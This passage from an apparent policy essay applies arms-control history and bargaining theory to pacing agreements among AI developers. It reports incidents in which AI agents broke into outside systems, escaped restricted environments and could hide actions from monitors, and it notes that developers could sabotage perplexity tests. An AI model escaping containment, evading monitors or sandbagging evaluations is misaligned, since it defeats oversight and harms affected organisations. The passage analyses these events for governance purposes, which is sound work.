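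North Korea could have begun enrichment as insurance against American delay, or as part of a plan to cheat from the beginning. Its archives remain closed, so nobody can use them to settle the question. But the evidence that the enrichment programme existed has grown stronger. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote in 2006 that the engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with centrifuges, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American experts a large enrichment plant.

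In this case, the agreement ended because the Americans learned the truth. Siegfried Hecker, one of those visitors and a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that the Americans should have kept the plutonium freeze while they dealt with enrichment, because walking away freed North Korea to use plutonium, the faster route. Parties to an AI agreement could face the same choice. If a developer secretly breaks one limit while observing a more important one, its rivals may do better to punish the breach than to abandon the whole agreement.

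### The INF Treaty, 1987–2019

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases and missile factories until 2001.

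Scholars who stress trust regard this as one of their best cases. Gorbachev accepted larger cuts than the Americans and let foreign inspectors into a very secretive country. Kydd treats such concessions as credible signals of Soviet intentions, because a government bent on expansion would have been unlikely to make them. American suspicion did fade over the following years.

But the treaty also removed weapons that made it dangerous to wait. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in around ten minutes. By Powell's argument about surprise attacks, if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, no division of it can satisfy both sides once each is about 11 percentage points more likely to win by striking first than by letting the other do so. Notes of Politburo meetings show Soviet leaders worrying about the Pershings and about what the arms race was costing them.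 Gorbachev could have signed for those reasons alone, though he may well have wanted to reassure the other side too.

The treaty's end is harder to judge. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a forbidden range, later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres and complained in turn that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Routine inspections had stopped by then. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container, but this could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

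A short programme of test flights and inspections might have settled the dispute if Russia was telling the truth. If it wasn't, as the United States and its NATO allies believed, inspections would only have confirmed the breach. Both governments were also unhappy that China, which had never signed, was building a large force of missiles of the banned kind. Russia and the United States had jointly invited other countries to join in 2007, without success. More trust between the two members could not have fixed this shift in power towards an outsider. Most internal records from these years are still secret, so historians cannot yet say how much China mattered to either decision.

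### Does mistrust explain long conflicts?

Powell thinks that explanations of war based on private information have two large weaknesses. One is that fighters in a long war eventually know each other too well for ignorance to explain why they keep fighting. Wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, but 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

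His other complaint is about how the models work. In the standard models, two fully informed rivals never fight. In the example with A and B, B can secure peace by giving A 0.54 and keeping 0.46, whereas fighting would leave it with 0.36. B gains by conceding however much A requires for peace, because conceding always saves what fighting would have destroyed.

Applied to 1939, this would mean that Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known what he wanted. Powell points to a letter that Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to the prime minister a few days before the war. Halifax could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell accepts that Germany's doubts about British resolve could still explain the events of 1939. He finds it much harder to use them to explain Germany's all-out attack in 1940, when Britain was already at war.

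Kydd's theory of trust offers a partial reply. Years of fighting may reveal how strong an enemy is without revealing what it would do if the other side disarmed. A sincere party also fights when it distrusts its opponent, so during the war it looks much like an exploitative one. Mistrust about motives could therefore survive a long conflict or even grow.

This reply defends the intentions explanation against Powell's point about time, but it also makes the two explanations more alike. The fighters fear how the enemy will behave once they have disarmed, and disarming is itself a shift in power. The question is then whether every opponent would exploit that shift or only some would.

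### When a shift matters because motives are in doubt

The basic power-shift model assumes that every opponent would exploit a gain in power. Someone who thinks some parties are sincere would expect a few of them to hold back. If some do, the danger of a shift depends on how much the declining side trusts the rising side.

The earlier numbers show how the two might combine. The declining side can get 5 by fighting today, and its rival offers it the whole of today's prize to keep the peace. Suppose a sincere rival would go on giving it 0.6 a period after power has shifted, while an exploitative one would give it only what it could still win by fighting. The declining side learns which kind it faces only after the shift. It then needs this much confidence that its rival is sincere:

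| Fall in its chance of winning | Minimum chance that the rival is sincere |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | none needed |
| 10 | 22% |
| 30 | 61% |
| 50 | 74% |

The declining side can tolerate being wrong about its rival when the shift is small, but an agreement involving a large shift requires both a sincere rival and good evidence of its sincerity. These figures are illustrative, and the 0.6 is generous, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact amount. A drafter can save the same agreement by reducing the shift or by raising trust. Here, reducing the shift from 30 to 10 points helps as much as raising trust from 22 to 61 per cent.

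The naval treaties offer some support for this view. In 1922 Britain accepted battleship equality with the United States, giving up the naval supremacy it had held for more than a century, and did not seriously consider fighting to keep it. Britain was also short of money and could not have won a building race, so trust was not its only reason for accepting equality. Still, in the 1930s British planners worried far more about Japan's fleet than about America's, which was larger.

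The objection is again that a rival may be sincere now but change its intentions later. If power has shifted permanently, a careful government will focus on what its rival could do and give little weight to what the rival wants now. Trust is therefore weak protection against a large, permanent shift in power, though it still helps against one the parties could later reverse.

AI may make the two problems harder to separate than warships or missiles did. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that no one can count AI capability the way they count planes, and that tests of it are imprecise. The United States and China could therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and both might enter a crisis expecting to win. Each could also fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage very quickly. Some analysts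 doubt that such an advantage is possible. Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to defeat, and others expect espionage to erase any lead. But Rendall and colleagues observe that even a mistaken fear of attack can make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

They also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If they are right about China, reassurance could still work. It would be more likely to work now than after one side had pulled well ahead, because each side could still recover from misjudging the other.

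### Questions for a diagnosis

A drafter can ask each party the following questions separately. Several answers may be yes. If a yes answer concerns a shift in power, the drafter should address that shift before relying on inspection, because accurate evidence that a party will lose power gives that party a reason to leave the agreement.

| Question for each party | What a yes points to | Remedy |
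|---|---|---|
| Would you accept these terms if you could see how strong your rival really is? | Private information about strength | Exchange data and let an outsider check it |
| Would you accept them if someone you trusted had your rival's capabilities? | Doubt about motives | Start with smaller stakes and ask for costly signals |
| Do you expect to be weaker, relative to your rival, before the agreement ends? | Shifting power | Limit the shift, or pay the declining side early |
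| Would you gain a lot by breaking the agreement first? | A first-move advantage | Remove the capability that gives the advantage, or shorten the time rivals need to respond |
| Could your leaders lose their jobs for complying? | Rivalry inside the party | Make compliance compulsory, so that no leader has to choose it |
| Could someone outside the agreement overtake you? | A shift towards an outsider | Bring the outsider in, or let the limits move with its progress |

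## Showing good faith at a cost: the AI companies' record

A developer that doubts a rival's motives wants to see the rival do something an insincere company would not do. Suppose being trusted is worth 1 to a sincere developer and 2 to one that plans to cheat, because the cheat also gets the chance to overtake everyone who held back. An act distinguishes the two only if the sincere developer would give up less than 1 by doing it and the cheat would give up more than 2. If they would give up 0.8 and 2.5, the sincere developer would gain 0.2 overall and the cheat would lose 0.5, so only the sincere one will do it.

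### Which sacrifices work

A sacrifice that costs both developers the same cannot meet this condition. At a cost of 0.9, both would pay, so rivals could not tell them apart. At a cost of 1.5, only the cheat would pay, because it gains more from being trusted. Burning a large sum of money to prove good faith could therefore look like evidence of bad faith.

In a later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it bears them up front, whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it arranges to bear a cost only if it goes back on its word. Sunk costs can reveal how much a government cares about an issue, because one that cares more will accept higher costs. When a cheat values being trusted more than an honest government does, sunk costs don't help, but tying hands does, because most of the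 cost falls on whoever breaks the promise.

Suppose a developer deposits 5 with a third party and loses it if an auditor finds a breach. The auditor catches 60 per cent of cheats but also wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest developers. The deposit costs an honest developer 0.5 on average and a cheat 3, which meets the condition. If the auditor catches only 15 per cent of cheats, no deposit works, because it would have to be above 13.3 to deter a cheat and below 10 for an honest developer to accept it. With these values of trust, the auditor must be more than twice as likely to accuse a cheat as an honest developer.

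Other acts hurt a cheat more than an honest developer because they take away something the cheat needs. A developer that lets outsiders watch its research gives up secrecy, which matters most to a company with something to hide. A developer that moves its best researchers from capabilities to safety loses people it would need in a race. A long halt can also hurt a developer that hopes to pull ahead more than one that is content to stay level.

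But a halt has this effect only if rivals can tell that it happened. A cheat that announces a halt and keeps working loses nothing unless someone exposes it. If it would lose 5 from exposure, the false announcement is worthwhile unless the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent.

### What the companies promised

AI companies give up little by expressing concern about AI, and people interpret such statements according to what they already believe. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to capture regulators. But Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Promises about conduct should be more informative, because rivals can later check them against what the company did.

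OpenAI made one of the earliest such commitments in its Charter of April 2018. It was worried that a race to build AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

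A rival's progress would trigger this promise, but doubt about the rival's motives would excuse OpenAI from keeping it, and OpenAI would judge both. The promise also required no sacrifice in 2018, when no rival was close. OpenAI has not since announced that any project has met these conditions.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more had joined by the following summer. The companies agreed to test new models before release, and to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. None of the commitments required a company to slow down or depended on what rivals did.

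In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each of the eight commitments and applied it to the 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 53 per cent. On securing model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

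These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well and said nothing about it would also get zero. But a rival, like the researchers, cannot tell whether a silent company complied.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks that would set thresholds for intolerable risk. They committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, some of which had not strictly met the deadline set in Seoul, the Paris summit of February 2025.

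The Seoul promise is strictly worded and makes no exception for a company whose rival pulls ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, so a developer that planned to cheat could have signed as easily as a sincere one.

### How they changed their promises

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, using a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic said it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. It also committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

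In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped its promise about ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise covered. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

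Anthropic did not blame its rivals for this change. Its explanation is closer to the argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) that companies should publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, because nobody yet knows how to manage AI risks well. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they list as open.

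That is a reasonable way to learn about a new risk, so a revision is not proof of bad faith. But a promise cannot bind a company that expects to rewrite it. A rival would at least want the company to announce and explain each change, so that the rival could tell whether it corrected a mistake or weakened the commitment.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The update said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had put a similar provision in its own policy six months earlier.

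OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's release, which everyone could see. This makes its promise easier to believe in one respect, since few people would expect a company to keep costly safeguards for ever while careless rivals took its customers. The clause resembles the threat that holds cartels together. But a single careless company, perhaps a newcomer that never promised anything, could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards.

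Anthropic went further with a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

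Anthropic feared losing ground, and it expected the companies that overtook it to be less careful. It seemed fairly confident that its rivals would not also pause, so better information about them would have done little to save the pledge unless it showed that they were in fact holding back. A rule that slowed everyone would have dealt with Anthropic's stated reason directly.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed at Seoul, where it accepted that it might have to stop developing a model regardless of what others did. But even a sincere company in a stag hunt races when it expects the others to race, so rivals can learn more from the dropped pledge about when Anthropic will hold back than about what it wants.

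### OpenAI's pauses

Both companies then held back some of their own work in 2026, with no agreement in force. OpenAI did so twice after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

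In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed. It reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

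Outsiders have partly confirmed that OpenAI had problems to fix. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

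OpenAI presents the September pause as restraint "at a real competitive cost", but it has not published a figure for that cost. It has also promised to slow or stop if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and cites the August pause as an example of keeping that promise.

For a rival, the pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI can stop its most important work at short notice, but weaker evidence that it would hold back for the sake of an agreement when its own systems were working properly. OpenAI had to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any company in that position, however ruthless, would have reason to stop and repair its systems, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and new regulation.

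### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay looks better in this respect, because the company says no incident forced it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before it trained its next generation of models. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei added that it would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

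The work Anthropic describes shows some of what it is giving up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are to follow, including leaders of capabilities research. Anthropic also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. But Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

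Critics doubted that anyone could verify the delay. The technology blog techtrenches.dev pointed out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway.

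The best evidence that the delay is real is the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so a lie would have been expensive. Even techtrenches.dev concedes for this reason that Anthropic probably moved something. Anthropic also filed the prospectus before the new start date, so it is less likely that the company noticed a gap in its schedule afterwards and presented it as restraint.

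In the essay, Amodei gives security and alignment as the main reasons for the delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that in the prospectus the company described a need to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, and listed the delay among the risks to its business. The two accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis, and a rival judging the company's good faith would care which purpose the delay served. A developer that planned to win the race would also want to protect its models from theft. Time spent on alignment is somewhat better evidence of good faith, though even a reckless company needs its models to obey it.

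Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that four of its models had gained access to outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. It responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and pausing riskier training environments. Those measures were separate from the pretraining delay, so Amodei's statement that no incident caused the delay could still be true. But Anthropic had plenty of practical reasons to look at its security at the time.

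### What six weeks cost

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes this warning and reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. Anthropic could therefore lose a lot of revenue if its precautions delayed a new model.

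Anthropic could probably bear the lost revenue, though. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would lose Anthropic roughly $800 million. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The tenth is a guess, but even if the true figure were three times as high, a company in Anthropic's position could afford the delay whether it was sincere or cheating. Anthropic will also pay the same for most of its rented chips whether or not it uses them, so it has a strong reason to use them for other work during the delay.

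Investors did not seem to mind Amodei's essay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent that day, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so it is unclear how much the essay contributed. If announcing restraint raises a company's share price, companies that do not intend to show any will want to announce it too.

The sacrifice that could distinguish the two kinds of developer is losing ground in the race. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leads between American companies are so short. But OpenAI had also lost time. Its two pauses add up to 25 days, and its largest run was delayed for longer. OpenAI's pauses covered a different kind of training, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Anthropic still gave up less ground than it would have against a rival at full speed.

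An earlier sacrifice was larger and easier to see. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a good part of its several-month lead. Customers knew from April that the model existed and that most of them could not buy it. But a developer can still use a model for research while withholding it from sale, so a company that cared only about reaching the next breakthrough might have found this sacrifice fairly easy.

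### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. He describes the 14-day wait as a small first step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

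The rule delays research by much less than two weeks, because researchers can go on using the previous model and lose only the new model's extra speed. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, the work they do in those 14 days would have taken about 11.7 days with it, so they lose 2.3 days. If it doubles the speed of research, they lose seven days.

So a developer gives up more by following the rule as AI takes over more of the research. That makes the rule a useful signal, because a developer counting on a runaway lead would find the rule hardest to keep. thezvi reads the prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement at the centre of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, two weeks could one day be a real sacrifice.

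Anthropic would also be tempted to skip the 14 days. As techtrenches.dev complains, Amodei has not said that anyone outside the company will check them or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, and the same experiment can often serve both. Diario TI also reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end the rule just when it became burdensome without breaking its word.

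A broader promise has a similar gap. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would learn this or why it would then stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks American developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious. A general halt would require a far greater sacrifice than six weeks, so no company is likely to send that signal alone.

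### How far a rival should change its mind

How much an act changes a rival's beliefs depends on how much more likely a sincere developer is to do it than a cheat is. Suppose a rival starts out 70 per cent confident that a developer is sincere, which is odds of 7 to 3. If a sincere developer is twice as likely as a cheat to act this way, the odds become 14 to 3, or 82 per cent. If both are equally likely to do it, confidence stays at 70 per cent. Confidence reaches the 80 per cent that an agreement needed in the earlier example only if a sincere developer is at least 1.7 times as likely as a cheat to do it.

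The ratios in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, and a reader who disagrees can put in others.

| Act | How much likelier from a sincere developer | Confidence afterwards, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the White House or Seoul commitments | 1 | 70% |
| Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause | 0.9 | 68% |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 1.1 | 72% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 1.2 | 74% |
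| Anthropic's six-week delay | 1.3 | 75% |
| The same delay, if outsiders had confirmed it | 2 | 82% |

Among the acts that have already happened, Anthropic's six-week delay gets the highest ratio because the company put it on record in advance, at some legal risk, and moved capabilities staff to other work. The ratio is below 1.7 because so much of the delay serves Anthropic's own interests and outsiders can't measure it. OpenAI's pause followed an escape that would have alarmed any developer. OpenAI's decision to publish a commercially sensitive measure of its models' progress may be better evidence of good faith than the pause, since rivals can use that information.

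The bottom row shows how much the missing confirmation matters. Anthropic could have earned most of the extra trust without waiting any longer, by letting someone else see the original schedule, the reasons for changing it and the date training began. Outside evaluators already work inside the company and might be able to provide that confirmation.

Even then, a rival would have learned only how Anthropic behaves when six weeks are at stake. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post expects Amodei to keep his word for now, because faking a pause would lose trust for a minor gain. The commenter makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. A rival that shares this view could become more confident that Anthropic will honour a modest agreement next year, but barely change its estimate of whether Anthropic would honour one in those last months.

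## Writing terms that rivals can keep

Developers that trust each other enough to negotiate must still agree on what to limit, at what level and for how long, what has to happen before the limit takes effect, and how a party may leave. Some terms reduce the shift in power that would tempt a party to break the agreement, while others only offer reassurance, which does little for a party that expects to fall behind.

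### Who supports pacing, and on what terms

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter named no limit and did not commit the signatories' employers.

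In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to coordinate with authoritarian states, but Anthropic could do neither alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. OpenAI later made the same commitment on evaluators.

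By the end of November the two companies were proposing different terms. OpenAI wanted common limits on capability, and Amodei wanted a law that included a waiting period. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said he fully supported OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and published a score for one of Microsoft's models, but that is a much smaller step than accepting a limit on capability.

Google DeepMind was more guarded. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that "being at the frontier is priority zero" and that humans would continue to oversee AI that improves AI (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Mathur mentions no common limit. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder he succeeded, had said in October that the wrong regulation is worse than none, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*).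 According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Google and xAI are among the companies with their own proposals, but these are less detailed than Amodei's. Meta and xAI are not known to have accepted or rejected a particular limit in late November.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's proposal in its *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

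Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options. OpenAI publishes the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

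| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model tested on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | "Groundbreaking results" |
| Next expected stage | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

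(The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms, as is conventional.) OpenAI measured these scores on its internal code, which it had kept out of the models' training data.

Pachocki's best argument is that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Developers can test only for dangers they have thought of, but a limit on general predictive skill might also hold back unforeseen ones.

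But companies can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total prediction error (log loss) of 100. A model that splits the passage into 125 tokens scores 0.8, while one that splits it into 160 scores 0.625 and appears to have passed OpenAI's next stage. Suleyman suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft's 0.819 is comparable with OpenAI's figures only because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test data.

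The choice of test data is harder to settle. A model trained on a lot of computer code will do better on a test made of it, even if the model is no more capable in general. Once a limit applies, developers also have a reason to score badly. Zach Stein-Perlman expects that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. An outside tester with several secret datasets would make such sabotage harder.

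The most serious objection is that perplexity doesn't capture what developers add after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Pachocki's proposal would have to rely heavily on its "other measurements".

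A cap also does not restrict research. Stein-Perlman warns that developers would keep finding better methods during the cap and could use them all once it ended. The parties would look equal during the agreement while one of them built up more unused methods, and hidden shifts in power like this make rivals act on suspicion.

OpenAI said on 30 November that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).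 Without an agreed test, a leading developer losing money at the limit could claim to have met the condition, and its rivals could dispute this.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Under Amodei's waiting period, a developer that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) says researchers would use the time for safety tests and better security. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a shorter version of the same idea.

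As with that rule, a developer would lose only the new model's extra speed during the wait. If the new model doubled the pace of research, a 90-day wait would set the developer back by 45 days. The delay matters more when each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose every new model doubles the speed of research, and a developer that has just finished one would need 240 days to produce another with its older tools. If it uses each new model immediately, the next three take 120, 60 and 30 days. With a 90-day wait, they take 165, 105 and 60 days. The wait lengthens the first interval by 38 per cent and doubles the last.

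This makes the waiting period one of the better remedies for a shift in power, because it slows the process that could turn a small lead into a decisive one. It may also be easier to negotiate. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar rule, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. It observes that people who doubt AI will improve itself quickly have little reason to object, since they expect the rule to change little. The public might also get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give everyone else time to respond.

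If the law covers only models that are "much more capable", a developer might take several small steps, none large enough to trigger the wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a full wait, so that small steps add up. The exemption for safety work would be as hard to police as the one in Anthropic's own rule, and the AI Futures Project would drop such exemptions if companies exploited them.

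### Limiting the computing power spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes pacing AI development by limiting the resources that go into making models better. Each company would record how it used its computing power and report the share that went to capabilities. In the paper's example, a company that isn't pacing uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, while one that is pacing uses 20 per cent for that research and 51 per cent to serve customers.

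They define capabilities work broadly, to include experiments with algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI systems to help with either. Work that improves both safety and capability also counts, so a company can't escape the limit by relabelling it as safety work.

A limit of this kind is easier to comply with than an outright halt because the company can sell the computing power it takes away from research. That income narrows the difference between what it earns by complying and what it could earn by cheating. A developer with three times its rival's chips also still has three times as much computing power for research, so signing does not by itself weaken either side's relative position.

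But a limit set as a fixed share becomes looser as companies buy more chips. If a developer's total computing power doubles every year, 20 per cent of the new total will exceed 66 per cent of the original total after about 21 months. The agreement would have to lower the share over time or set an absolute amount. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips, which is why a METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure.

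The AI Futures Project proposes minimums instead of a cap. Companies might have to use 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. They would have to publish almost all the code and results of the safety research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would therefore pay for all the work and give its competitors the benefits, so it would have little reason to try. The regulator could start the safety minimum at 5 per cent while it learned what kind of work the rule produced.

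This is a clever way to make a term self-enforcing, but the published safety research might be less useful if companies kept their best models out of it to protect their secrets. The AI Futures Project also finds that a constant share adds most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when the danger is smaller. The nine-month rule would allow faster progress at those levels and slower progress later. A drafter could combine the two, using the share to slow research now and the nine-month rule to slow it once AI does most of the research.

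### Pausing when someone's model fails a test

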